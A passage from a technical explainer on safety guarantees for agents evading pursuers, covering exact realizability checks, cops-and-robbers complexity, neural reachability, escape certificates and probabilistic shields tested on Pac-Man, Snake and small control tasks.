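| Equal | open plane | above zero | 1 or more | only from outside the interior of the convex hull of their capture discs |
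| Equal | disc | zero | 1 | yes |
| Equal | disc | zero | 2 or more | no |
| Equal | disc | above zero | 1 or more | no |
| Faster | open plane | zero | any finite number | yes |
| Faster | open plane | above zero | enough to form a closed ring | not from inside the ring |

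## How can a designer find out whether a guarantee exists?

A theorem answers the question for some designs. For example, an agent in a single-floor maze has no hard guarantee against three pursuers, but an agent in the open that is as fast as its pursuers has one if it starts outside their convex hull. Most designs fit no theorem exactly, so the designer has to compute the answer. This can take so much computation that the designer may be tempted to rely on testing instead.

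### What 500 test runs missed

Kim and colleagues give an example of how testing can mislead. Their robot navigates unknown surroundings with distance sensors, and its shield enforces two kinds of rule. The collision rules forbid the robot to turn when an obstacle is too close or to drive further than the free distance ahead. The loop rule forbids it to repeat an action in the same place, because a robot that only avoids collisions tends to get stuck in front of an obstacle until time runs out. To apply the loop rule, the shield stores the robot's recent positions and actions, rounded to coarse cells.

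Either kind of rule is easy to satisfy alone. A robot hemmed in by obstacles can obey the collision rules by standing still, but the loop rule soon forbids that too. If the memory is long and the cells are coarse, the robot may have no permitted action left. Kim and colleagues ran 500 test episodes for each of nine settings and counted the episodes in which this happened:

| Steps remembered | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
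|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

Four settings had no failures. An exact check showed that one of them, with 100 remembered steps and 30 action cells, is still unrealizable, because some combination of sensor readings and remembered steps leaves the robot no permitted action.

If 500 independent episodes run without a failure, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of similar episodes would fail. This figure applies only to surroundings drawn at random in the same way, and a pursuer that looks for a failing case might produce one every time.

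The exact check replaces the episodes with a logical question. The designer writes the rules as a formula φ(*a*, *o*, *h*), where *a* is the action, *o* the observation and *h* the shield's memory, and asks whether

for every *o* and *h* there is an *a* such that φ(*a*, *o*, *h*) holds.

Sensor readings are real numbers, so nobody can try them all, but algorithms can decide statements of this kind by algebra.

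Rules that span several time steps are harder to check. If a formula can refer freely to previous values of its variables, the question becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm is certain to finish. Kim and colleagues prove that the designer can avoid this when the relevant part of the next state follows from the current state and the action. For a robot at position *x* that moves by *a*, the rule "do not be in this region at the next step" becomes "do not choose an *a* for which *x* + *a* is in this region", which involves only current values. This works for a robot among walls but is less suited to pursuers, because their next positions depend on their own choices.

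Kim and colleagues point out that the check covers every state, including states that a shielded agent could never reach, so it may reject a shield that would never fail in use. Passing the check guarantees safety only if the model is accurate. In a configuration that had passed, a robot whose policy received no sensor data collided in about 1% of runs because the shield's own sensors missed part of the surroundings.

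### The cost of an exact answer

For a finite chase, the backward marking of lost states gives an exact answer for every state, and the work is proportional to the number of states and moves. The difficulty is the number of states. In a maze with 400 cells, *k* pursuers and the agent can occupy 400^(*k*+1) combinations of positions:

| Pursuers | Combinations of positions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 160,000 |
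| 2 | 64 million |
| 3 | 25.6 billion |
| 4 | about 10 trillion |

If the pursuers are interchangeable, it does not matter which of them is where, and this reduces the last figure to about 433 billion. Storing one bit for each takes 54 gigabytes, which a large workstation can hold. A fifth pursuer would raise this to more than four terabytes. The designer can also save work by letting the pursuers move one after another within their turn. Four pursuers with five options each have 625 joint moves, but if they move in sequence, there are only five options to consider at a time. The outcome is the same because the agent waits until all of them have moved.

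Only the first two rows matter in a single-floor maze, because three pursuers always win there. If the maze has one bridge, the third row matters too, because the general theorem then guarantees capture only with four pursuers.

For any fixed number of pursuers, the number of combinations is a polynomial in the number of cells, so the marking takes polynomial time. When the number of pursuers is part of the question, it appears in the exponent, and the marking no longer takes polynomial time. William Kinnersley proved in 2015 that finding the cop number of an arbitrary network is EXPTIME-complete (cited in *Domain Design for the Cops and Robbers Problem*, Little, Mann and colleagues, 2026). An algorithm can therefore solve the problem in exponential time, and every other problem solvable in exponential time can be translated efficiently into this one. Some of those problems provably have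 no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. This conclusion does not depend on any unproved assumption, such as P differing from NP.

In *Fine-Grained Lower Bounds on Cops and Robbers*, Brandt, Pettie and Uitto (2018) concluded that no algorithm can do much better than *n*^*k* steps for a fixed number *k* of pursuers on *n* vertices, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. They also gave a lower bound for computing the cop number that grows exponentially with √*n*. This bound assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof. It also refutes the strong version, as Lance Fortnow explained that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month,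 in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

Both of these lower bounds have therefore lost their support. They could still be true, and the refutation does not itself provide a faster way to solve chases, but designers no longer have this reason to think that backward marking is close to the best possible method for a fixed number of pursuers. Kinnersley's theorem, which assumes neither hypothesis, implies that the time needed to find the cop number grows at least as fast as 2 to the power *n*^ε for some positive ε, but it does not show that ε is as large as one half.

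### Searching forwards from one state

Backward marking classifies every state, but a designer may only care about one. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) compares three ways to decide whether a safe strategy exists from a given state. Its problems include driving, delivery and balancing tasks. In some, such as the delivery tasks, an action can have several outcomes, and the strategy must be safe for all of them. An outcome that the strategy cannot control therefore plays the same role as a pursuer's move.

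The algorithm Prop-𝒰 is a version of backward marking and takes time linear in the number of transitions. On the benchmarks, it ran out of memory before marking anything beyond the forbidden states. The largest benchmarks have 80 variables with values up to 70, so there are far too many forbidden states to list. A compressed representation of the states also grew too large after a few steps.

TarjanSafe, an earlier algorithm, searches forwards from the given state and stops as soon as it finds a safe strategy. It is usually fast, but it sometimes explores the same states repeatedly. Schmalz and Jain construct a family of problems with 2*d* + 2 states in which TarjanSafe follows 2^*d* different paths, so with *d* = 30 it follows about a billion paths through only 62 states.

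Their own algorithm, iPI, avoids this repetition:

1. Guess a strategy and follow it from the given state through every possible outcome.
2. Mark a state as unsafe if every action there can lead to a state already known to be unsafe.
3. If the strategy runs into unsafe states, change it to avoid them and repeat. Stop when a pass meets no unsafe state or when the starting state itself is marked.

Every unsuccessful pass marks at least one new state, so there cannot be more passes than states, and the total time is polynomial. The algorithm solved almost all the benchmarks within a second.

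Forward search can be so fast because a safety proof for one state only has to cover the states that can occur while the agent follows its strategy. In a chase, however, this helps less than these benchmarks suggest. Pursuers can walk wherever they like, so a strategy that evades them forever must include a response to every arrangement of pursuers. Two pursuers in the 400-cell maze have 160,000 possible arrangements, compared with 64 million combinations that include the agent's position. Four pursuers have 25.6 billion arrangements. A forward search that lists states one by one therefore reduces the number of states by at most a factor of 400. To reduce it further, the designer needs a rule that covers many arrangements at once, like Ghai's two rules for generalized Petersen graphs.

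Little and colleagues apply forward search directly to Cops and Robbers by turning it into a planning problem. The planner controls the agent, and the pursuers' moves are non-deterministic, so a valid plan needs a reply to every move they might make. All players begin on an extra vertex with one-way links into the network. The pursuers enter first and the agent last, so a single run covers every starting placement.

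Planners normally search for a way to reach a goal, but the agent only has to avoid capture. Little and colleagues therefore follow each of the agent's moves with a random event that may end the game with the agent as the survivor. A plan solves this modified problem if no sequence of pursuer moves can lead to capture before the game ends this way. Such a plan is equivalent to a strategy for evading capture forever. Schmalz and Jain give a general version of this translation.

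On a laptop, the planner took 38 minutes to go through all 853 connected networks with seven vertices. The agent could evade one pursuer on 450 of them and two pursuers on none, so 403 have cop number one and the other 450 have cop number two. When the agent was allowed two moves a turn, it could evade one pursuer on 503 networks. The run with two pursuers took almost two hours. For 2,162 networks with six vertices and one-way edges, adding a second pursuer increased the time from an hour and a half to almost 18 hours.

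These times are long for such small games. Two pursuers and an agent on seven vertices have only 343 combinations of positions, which backward marking could process in a fraction of a second. The planning version is useful mainly because researchers can change the rules by editing a short description, and it produces strategies that people can read.

The planner's positive results are also more reliable than its negative ones. Anyone can check a plan it finds, but unless the search was complete, failing to find one doesn't prove that the pursuers can win. Little and colleagues noticed that the planner failed to find some strategies in which the agent waits and then doubles back. The pursuer could win anyway in those examples, but they could not rule out that the planner misses real escapes in other cases.

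### From grids to neural networks

In a continuous game, the Hamilton-Jacobi value function *V* separates safe states from unsafe ones. The standard way to compute it is to divide the state space into a grid and work backwards in time. With 100 grid points per dimension, a game between two vehicles described by relative position and heading needs a million points. A game with six dimensions needs a trillion, and one with ten needs 10²⁰. Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues (2025), in *MADR*, put the practical limit of grid methods at fewer than six dimensions, although they solved one six-dimensional game this way for comparison. One car takes three or four dimensions, so an agent and two pursuers in a walled arena are well beyond the limit.

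Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate *V*. A network takes a state and returns an estimate of its value, so nobody has to store a grid. One training method samples states and penalises the network wherever its output violates the partial differential equation. This method needs accurate slopes of *V*, which are hard to learn where *V* has sharp edges. Another method trains an agent and an adversary against each other, but what each side has to learn keeps changing as the other improves. Teoh and colleagues add simulated games to the first method. One side tries many control sequences while the other follows the current network, and then they swap roles.

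In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) train a neural network backwards from the end of the game, one short time window at a time. To find good moves, they compare the network's values after extreme actions, such as steering fully left and fully right. In many continuous-time models the best action is always an extreme one, so this comparison can replace calculating slopes.

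Feng and colleagues tested the method on a ten-dimensional game between one agent and two pursuers in a square arena, 10 units wide, with a round obstacle in the middle. The pursuers drive at a constant speed of 1. The agent can drive at any speed up to 2 and turn slightly more sharply than the pursuers. The pursuers win if either comes within 0.75 units of the agent or if the agent crashes, but they must also avoid crashing. The researchers compared the learned strategies with a standard planner that simulates many random control sequences and favours the best. Under this planner, each pursuer chased the agent on its own. The table shows how often the pursuers won.

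| | Agent uses the planner | Agent uses the learned strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuers use the planner | 36% | 0% |
| Pursuers use the learned strategy | 88% | 42% |

The learned agent escaped the planner's pursuers in all 50 trials but lost 42% of its games against pursuers that had learned to work together. A designer who had tested it only against the first team might have concluded that it was safe. The designer also couldn't tell from the 42% loss rate how often the agent could have been safe. The pursuers may have been able to force a win from 42% of the starting positions, or one or both sides may have played badly.

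### Why a learned value needs an error bound

If the designer knows that a network's estimate is never wrong by more than ε, an estimate above ε proves that the true value is positive, so the agent can stay safe. If ε is unknown, even a large positive estimate does not guarantee that the agent can stay safe. A small average error is not enough, because pursuers can steer the game towards the states where the error is largest.

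The errors can be large. Teoh and colleagues compared three networks with a grid solution for a six-dimensional chase between two simulated cars. In the grid solution, the agent could not guarantee its safety in 7.51% of the region they examined. Their own network's estimate was 7.82%, which is slightly cautious. The estimate was 4.60% for DeepReach, which learns from the differential equation alone, and 0.37% for ISAACS, which trains two opponents against each other. DeepReach therefore missed at least 39% of the unsafe region, and ISAACS at least 95%. ISAACS still scored 0.928 out of 1 for overlap with the grid solution, because most of the region is safe and the score counts agreement there.

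Grid solutions have errors too. Teoh and colleagues started 100 games from states that the grid solution classed as safe by a small margin. The pursuer caught the agent in 10 of them, even though both sides followed the grid solution. In a four-dimensional game, Feng and colleagues counted 1,569 collisions among 20,000 runs in which a grid solver had predicted safety, compared with 206 for their network. So a hard guarantee from a grid also needs a bound on the numerical error, or a safety margin large enough to cover it.

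Restricting the players to extreme actions introduces another error. Feng and colleagues show that with only one player this makes the result cautious, since the agent may have better options than those considered. In a game, the restriction also applies to the pursuers. If a pursuer's best move is a moderate turn, leaving it out makes the agent look safer than it is. The error shrinks with shorter time steps, but a designer with a fixed time step would have to bound it.

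A designer can check a learned safe region by sampling states from it and simulating what happens. Feng and colleagues did this for a drone that has to fly through a gate. A network trained by reinforcement learning classed 68% of all states as safe, but they could not verify any part of that region. Their own network classed 3.73% as safe, and they verified a region covering 3.65%. "Verified" means that, with very high confidence, at most 1% of the states in the region lead to a violation. This is good evidence that the network works, but not a hard guarantee. The gate task also had no adversary. With pursuers, the simulations would have to include the pursuers' best play, which a learned pursuer may not find.

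### Certificates that decide only some states

A designer who cannot compute the whole winning region may still be able to prove that particular states are inside or outside it. A one-sided certificate is a test that proves one of these outcomes when it succeeds and leaves the state undecided when it fails. For example, the minimum-degree bound for networks can prove that *k* pursuers are too few, but a network that fails the test may still need more than *k*.

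Iskender (2026), in *Convex Pursuit–Evasion Games for Spacecraft Proximity Operations on Circular and Elliptical Orbits*, constructs such tests for a satellite (the agent) evading an inspection craft that tries to approach it. Whether the satellite escapes depends on its distance from the inspector at a fixed final time. An exact solution would need eight dimensions for two craft and twelve for three, but the tests need only the set of positions that each craft can reach by that time.

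For any direction **d**, let *h*_P(**d**) be the furthest the pursuer can get in that direction, and *h*_A(**d**) the furthest the agent can get. With capture radius *r*, the escape certificate is

φ = min over **d** of [*h*_P(**d**) − *h*_A(**d**)] + *r*.

If φ is negative, there is a direction in which the agent can get more than *r* ahead of any position the pursuer can reach. If the agent thrusts that way, it ends at least *r* − φ from the pursuer, whatever the pursuer does. A computer can try only finitely many directions, so it may miss an escape, but any escape it finds is valid.

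A second certificate proves capture. The designer draws a polygon around all the positions the agent can reach and looks for a pursuer plan that ends within distance *r* of every corner. Such a plan captures the agent whatever the agent does.

In Iskender's main example, the inspector starts 360 metres from the satellite, has twice its thrust, and would capture it by being within 50 metres after 300 seconds. The escape certificate is −22.3 metres, so the satellite can guarantee a final distance of at least 72.3 metres. The capture test gives 319.7 metres, which is far too high to prove capture. When the two spacecraft followed strategies from a separate solver, they ended 72.6 metres apart, so the escape bound was almost exact.

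In this example, some pairs of plans would bring the two craft to the same point, so capture is possible. But the inspector cannot force it because it does not know the satellite's plan in advance. A designer who checked only whether the reachable sets overlap would wrongly conclude that the satellite has no guarantee.

The escape certificate was negative in 150 of 200 trials with varied starting conditions, and the satellite escaped in all 150 under the solver's strategies. The inspector captured it in the other 50. The certificate thus predicted every outcome, although it proves nothing when it is not negative. Iskender notes that few trials were near the boundary, where such predictions would be most likely to fail.

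With several pursuers, the agent needs one direction in which it can outdistance all of them. For equally fast players in an open plane, such a direction exists exactly when the agent is outside the convex hull of the pursuers' capture discs, so the certificate matches the known condition for escape. In Iskender's example with two inspectors, the satellite has an escape certificate against each one alone, with values of −98.6 and −103.9 metres, but the joint value is +70.0 metres, so it has no certificate against both together.

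A positive value means only that no single direction works against both inspectors. Iskender calls the satellite "jointly inescapable" in this case, but the theorem does not prove that. The certificate leaves undecided whether the satellite can escape by other means. In the simulation, the satellite ended 136.8 metres from the nearer inspector, well outside the capture radius.

The certificate also covers only the final moment. In the previous section's example, 32 pursuers form a ring 10 metres from the agent, each with a speed of 1 metre per second and a capture radius of 1 metre. If the agent can run at 3 metres per second, the joint certificate for a 20-second chase is −29 metres, which guarantees a final distance of 30 metres. But the agent would have to pass through the closed ring to get that far, and the pursuers would catch it there. To guarantee that the agent is never caught, the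 designer has to show that one plan keeps it clear of every pursuer throughout the chase.

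## Can a shield promise low risk where it cannot promise safety?

When no hard guarantee exists, a designer can still ask how likely a capture is. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the case for this with sensors that occasionally fail. Assuming a sensor never fails is too optimistic, and assuming it always fails is too pessimistic to be useful, so the designer assigns a probability to failure. Similarly, if the designer knows how likely each pursuer is to make each move, a shield can keep the risk of capture low over the next few moves, though keeping it low over a long chase is much harder.

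### From worst cases to probabilities

The standard model is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function *P*, where *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability of reaching state *s*′ if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on the history. In a chase, the state again records everyone's position. The agent still chooses its moves, but each pursuer now moves at random, with fixed probabilities that may depend on the agent's position.

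Let a step consist of one move by the agent and one by each pursuer, and let *R*ₕ(*s*) be the smallest risk of reaching a forbidden state within *h* steps. It is 1 if *s* is forbidden, and *R*₀(*s*) is 0 for every other state. For longer horizons,

*R*ₕ(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *R*ₕ₋₁(*s*′), summed over all *s*′, and *R*ₕ(*s*) = min over *a* of *R*ₕ(*s*, *a*).

The only difference from the safety game is that the first equation averages over the pursuers' moves instead of taking the worst case.

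On the ring of six cells, the agent loses the safety game if it is about to move and there is a pursuer two cells away on each side. Suppose instead that each pursuer stays, steps left or steps right with probability 1/3 each. If the agent stays, it next faces one of nine equally likely arrangements. In one, both pursuers are beside it, and the lowest risk it can achieve on the following step is 5/9. In two others the lowest risk is 1/3, and in the remaining six the agent can avoid any immediate risk. The two-step risk of staying is therefore 11/81, or 13.6%, compared with 37.0% if the agent first steps to either side.

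### The delta-shield

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced a shield that blocks an action if its risk is too high compared with that of the safest action. The designer picks a number δ between 0 and 1, and the delta-shield allows action *a* in state *s* when

δ · *R*ₕ(*s*, *a*) ≤ *R*ₕ(*s*).

With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the smallest possible risk. On the ring that limit is 27.2%, so the agent has to stay. With δ = 0.3 the limit is 45.3%, and all three moves are allowed. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

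The safest action always passes this test, because multiplying its risk by a number no larger than 1 cannot increase it. The agent therefore always has at least one allowed action. A fixed limit does not guarantee this. A limit of 5%, for example, would block every move on the ring, so the designer would need a fallback rule, such as braking, landing or taking the safest action available.

A drawback of a relative test is that it allows more risk when the agent is already in danger. If some action carries no risk within the horizon, the shield allows only actions without risk, for any δ above 0. But if the safest action carries a 40% risk, a shield with δ = 0.5 lets the agent choose one with an 80% risk. Jansen and colleagues point out that the designer can change δ while the agent is running, and can set it to 1 in critical situations.

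Fixed limits can still be useful if the agent starts somewhere safe. In a demonstration from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone delivers a parcel among buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that wind pushes it off course. The shields look 20 steps ahead and limit the risk to 0, 3% or 5%. With a limit of 0, the drone learned to fly all the way round a building. The other two limits let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. Agents with these two limits learned faster and earned more reward than the agent with the strictest shield or the one with no shield.

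### How permitted risks add up

The shield assigns a risk to each action on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. A learning agent may not, because the shield lets it take another risk on the next step.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a process in which the risk must stay below 10% over four steps. At each step the agent chooses action A or B, and it meets the requirement if it takes B at most once. Suppose that B carries a 6% risk each time and A carries none. The shield allows B at the first step because taking A from then on would keep the risk within the limit. It allows B at every later step for the same reason, so an agent can take B all four times and run a total risk of 21.9%.

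The designer could instead forbid B. That works here, but in other processes it can leave the agent with no permitted action even though safe strategies exist. Alternatively, the shield could track the risks already taken and allow B only once. The survey describes such shields as conservative and hard to compute, because they restrict the agent for risks it has already survived. It favors the shield that lets the agent take B every time, which can break the overall limit.

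A limited horizon has a similar effect. Jansen and colleagues looked only a few steps ahead, partly because the risk over an unlimited time is often 1 whatever the agent does. This is the case with the two random pursuers on the ring. From any position, some sequence of at most three joint moves catches the agent, and the pursuers make each of these moves with a probability of at least 1/9. They therefore have at least a 1 in 729 chance of catching it in every three turns, and in an endless chase they almost surely catch it. With an unlimited horizon, every action would have the same risk, and the shield would block none of them.

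With a short horizon, the shield can distinguish actions by their risk but may not detect a trap that closes later. It recalculates on every step, so it will eventually detect the trap, but by then every available action may be risky. The designer can match the horizon to the length of the mission, the battery life or the time an emergency procedure takes, if the computer can calculate that far ahead.

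The probabilities may also be wrong. Suppose the agent on the ring has a pursuer on either side and stays where it is. If each pursuer steps onto the agent with probability 1/3, the risk on that step is 56%. If the true probability is 90%, the risk is 99%. A pursuer that learns how the shield works might change its behaviour in this way, and earlier observations would then be little use for estimating the risk.

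### Pac-Man with one to four ghosts

Jansen and colleagues tested the delta-shield on the arcade game Pac-Man. The agent has to collect every dot in a maze without being caught by the ghosts. It gains 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. An episode ends when the agent clears the maze or is caught.

The researchers first had to find out how the ghosts move. They watched each ghost in small mazes and counted how often it took each passage when the agent was in a given zone relative to it, such as near or far, north or south. They divided these counts by their total to estimate the probability that the ghost would take each passage. Because the zones are relative to the ghost, the same model could be used in larger mazes.

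The safety model left out the dots, which affect the score but not the danger. In one maze, this cut the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹². The researchers then computed the risk over the next ten steps for each position separately, so each calculation involved only about a million states. The largest maze still took nearly six hours on one processor core. During play, they relaxed the shield whenever the agent stopped making progress.

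The agent was a simple learner that used the distance to the nearest dot and whether a ghost was close. The scores and win rates are averages over 300 training episodes.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
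| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The shield raised the score in every maze. With four ghosts, the shielded agent averaged 340 points despite the penalty for capture, so it must have collected more than 90 dots in an average episode, but it never cleared the maze. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a shield that looks ten steps ahead cannot prevent the ghosts from encircling the agent before it can win.

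The mazes with more ghosts were also larger, and a larger maze takes longer to clear, which gives the ghosts more time. A rough calculation suggests that maze size explains only part of the fall in the win rate. If the risk per step were the same everywhere and the number of steps were proportional to the maze's area, a win rate of 0.84 in the smallest maze would fall to 0.75, 0.62 and 0.15 in the others. The actual rates were much lower. Separating the two effects properly would have required varying the number of ghosts within one maze.

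The theorem about three pursuers in a single-floor maze does not explain the result either, because it assumes that the pursuers play their best, but these ghosts chose their moves with fixed probabilities.

In a second experiment, the agent was a fork-lift truck that had to collect packages in a warehouse and take them to the exit without colliding with other trucks. The researchers varied the number of crossings at which the shield was active, starting with those closest to the exit, where all the trucks have to go. Without a shield, the agent completed 16% of episodes. Shielding two crossings raised this to 31%, and shielding eight raised it to 71%. Shielding more than eight had very little further effect. All the other episodes ended in collisions, so even with eight crossings shielded, the agent crashed in 29% of episodes.

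### Combining the risks from separate pursuers

To keep the number of states manageable, Jansen and colleagues computed the risk from each adversary separately. They then combined the results with the inclusion-exclusion principle, on the grounds that a crash with one adversary is statistically independent of a crash with another. For two pursuers with separate risks *r*₁ and *r*₂, this gives

*r* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ − *r*₁*r*₂.

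The formula is exact if the agent follows a route fixed in advance and the pursuers move independently. But *r*₁ is the risk when the agent does its best to avoid the first pursuer, and *r*₂ is the risk when it does its best to avoid the second. The agent may need a different route for each, and it can follow only one.

The table gives the two-step risks on the ring when the agent has a random pursuer two cells away on each side.

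| Agent's first move | Left pursuer alone | Right pursuer alone | Combined by the formula | True joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.6% |
| Step right | 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 37.0% |

The formula misses the case where both pursuers come closer at once.

The error can be as large as possible. Suppose the left pursuer always steps clockwise and the right one anticlockwise, so each moves towards the agent. Each separate risk of staying is still zero, so the formula gives a combined risk of zero however far ahead the shield looks. The true risk is 1, because the pursuers will catch the agent within two turns.

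This suggests another explanation for the Pac-Man results. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) confirms that the calculation for the four-ghost game covered one ghost at a time. A shield built this way can miss an encirclement, even one that happens well within ten steps. The experiment cannot show how many captures were due to this problem and how many to the short horizon, but looking further ahead would have fixed only the second.

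### Computing the risk during play

Most of the positions in Jansen and colleagues' six-hour calculation never occur in a given game, so Könighofer and colleagues compute the risk while the agent is running. An agent in a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the next crossing, and the shield uses this time to work out the risk of each option there. The calculation covers every position the adversaries could have reached by then and what could happen over the next *h* steps. If an adversary commits to a corridor in the meantime, the shield can update the result.

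They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player tries to collect five apples before the other without crashing. With a horizon of 15 steps, the shielded agent lost no training games by crashing. After training, it won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% for an agent trained without a shield.

Every calculation took less than a second for horizons up to 17 steps. At 20 steps the slowest took about three seconds, and near 30 the average was more than ten seconds. The time grows exponentially with the horizon, so a faster computer allows only a few more steps.

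The method can be applied to several adversaries jointly, which would avoid the error on the ring, but each added adversary would increase the number of combinations to consider. The Snake experiment shows that a shield can look more than ten steps ahead in real time, but because the experiment had only one opponent, it does not test whether a shield can prevent an encirclement.

### Budgets and backup policies

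Recent shields deal with accumulating risks by giving the agent a risk budget. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies, one to pursue the task and a backup only to stay safe. At each step *t*, the shield estimates what the risk would be if the agent took its preferred action and the backup then took over permanently. If this risk is below a limit ε*ₜ*, the agent may take its preferred action. Otherwise the backup chooses the action.

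The limits must add up to at most ε, the total risk the designer is willing to accept. For an endless task, they can shrink over time. For example, the limits ε*ₜ* = 6ε/(π²(*t* + 1)²), counting steps from 0, add up to exactly ε.

Goodall and Belardinelli state a theorem that the total risk is then at most ε, provided that the backup's own risk at the start is below ε. This is not quite right, because the proof leaves out the risk of the steps on which the backup acts. Suppose ε is 10% over four steps, or 2.5% per step. On the first step, every action carries a 9% risk, so the backup has to act. On each of the other three steps, a risk-free action is available, but the agent prefers one with a 2.4% risk, and the shield allows it. The total risk is 15.4%.

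A corrected bound follows from tracking *V*, the risk of a violation if the backup took over now, which counts as 1 once a violation has happened. While the backup acts, the expected value of *V* stays the same. When the shield allows the agent's own action at step *t*, it rises by at most ε*ₜ*. The total risk is therefore at most the backup's initial risk plus the sum of the ε*ₜ*. To keep the total below ε, the designer has to subtract the initial risk from ε before dividing the rest among the steps.

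Dividing the budget equally can make the shield too strict. In the earlier example with actions A and B, a limit of 2.5% per step rules out B, although taking it once would be acceptable. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also describe a running budget, from which the shield deducts only the immediate risk of each step. An agent that survives one use of B can accept a further risk of about 4.3%, so the shield blocks B from then on. At least in a process this simple, the running budget achieves what the survey described as hard to compute.

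One of the researchers' tests, Mini Pacman, has one ghost, one piece of food and 8,124 states. The ghost moves at random 60% of the time and otherwise heads for the agent. The agent earns 1 point for eating the food and must avoid the ghost for up to 100 steps. The target is to avoid capture in 99% of episodes. The researchers compared their method with ProbShield, a 2025 method that spreads the permitted risk over the possible next states, and with ordinary Q-learning without a shield.

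| Method | Information about the ghost | Average reward | Episodes without a capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no shield | none | 0.989 | 39.6% |
| RECREG | exact probabilities | 0.995 | 99.7% |
| ProbShield | exact probabilities | 0.966 | 99.3% |
| RECREG | probabilities estimated from experience | 0.063 | 98.4% |
| RECREG | none; learns the risks directly | 0.912 | 89.4% |

Only the two shields with exact probabilities met the target. With estimated probabilities, the agent came close to meeting it but hardly ever reached the food. With directly learned risks, it usually ate the food, but the ghost caught it in more than a tenth of episodes. The tests used a single ghost in a very small maze, so they give little reason to expect a reliable promise against several ghosts whose behaviour the agent has to learn.

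The guarantee also requires a great deal of data when the probabilities are estimated. The agent must try every action in every state a number of times that grows with the number of states multiplied by (*H*/ε′)², where *H* is the horizon and ε′ the permitted error. With the horizon of 20 and the error of 0.0005 used in the experiments, Mini Pacman would require more than ten trillion tries of each action in each state. The bound is loose because each state has only a few possible successors, but accounting for this would still leave billions of tries.

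The guarantee also assumes that any action whose risk is too high can be recognized as such within *H* steps. That is reasonable for a car that can no longer stop before a wall. In a chase, *H* may have to be much larger, since the two pursuers on a ring of a hundred cells can need fifty turns.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) deals with machines that move continuously. It uses a backup built in advance by the designer and a region where this backup can keep the machine safe forever. The agent may leave the region as long as the backup could very probably bring it back within a fixed number of steps. Since the machine starts inside the region, the backup's initial risk is zero, so the limits alone bound the total risk.

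The machine learns how it moves from experience, using Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that estimate their own uncertainty. This lets the shield calculate very small risks directly. To certify a risk of 1 in 10,000 by simulation, with 99% confidence, it would need about 46,000 simulated runs at every step, all without a violation. In ten control tasks, such as balancing a pole or steering round obstacles, the shielded agents had no violations at the end of training, although some occurred early on, before the models were accurate. In the most complex task, a hopping robot, the robot never fell, but only because the shield overrode the agent at every step and kept the backup in control.

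None of these tasks included a pursuer. Against pursuers, the method would need a region where the backup can keep the agent safe whatever the pursuers do. On the ring with two pursuers, there is no such region for the backup to take the agent to.

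## Which assumptions about the adversaries restore a hard guarantee?

An agent that has no safety guarantee against unrestricted pursuers may still have one against pursuers who obey a limit, such as a cap on their speed or number of moves, or a fixed order in which they act. The guarantee depends on the pursuers keeping to the limit, but it is still a hard guarantee because it covers the worst they can do within that limit, and the designer doesn't need to assign probabilities to their moves.

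On the ring of six cells, two pursuers who start opposite the agent always catch it. But if they have fuel for only three steps between them, the agent can stay safe forever. The gaps between the agent and the two pursuers initially add up to six, and each step reduces this sum by at most one, so it cannot fall below three. While the sum is at least four, the agent can keep both pursuers at least two cells away. When it reaches three, the pursuers have no fuel left. With fuel for a fourth step they win, because at a sum of three the agent cannot avoid ending its turn next to one of them.

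A limit on the pursuers may help in one setting but not in another. Slower pursuers still catch the agent on the ring because it is stuck between them, but in the open plane a slight speed advantage lets the agent evade any finite number of point-sized pursuers.

### Removing moves from the game

Hsain and Almuhammadi build the limit into the safety game by writing two specifications, one for what the defender must prevent and one for what the attacker may do. Each state must record everything the two specifications refer to. On the ring, this includes the number of steps the pursuers have left, which raises the number of states from 432 to 1,728.

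States that violate the defender's specification are forbidden, and the algorithm works backward from them to mark lost states. The attacker's specification rules out some of the pursuers' moves, so the algorithm marks a pursuer state as lost only if a permitted move leads from it to a lost state.

If a designer treated a breach of the limit as one more forbidden state, the pursuers could win by cheating. On the ring, they could step back and forth until they had taken a fourth step, and the game would count this as a loss for the agent even if they never came near it. They could do this from any state, so the marking would cover every state.

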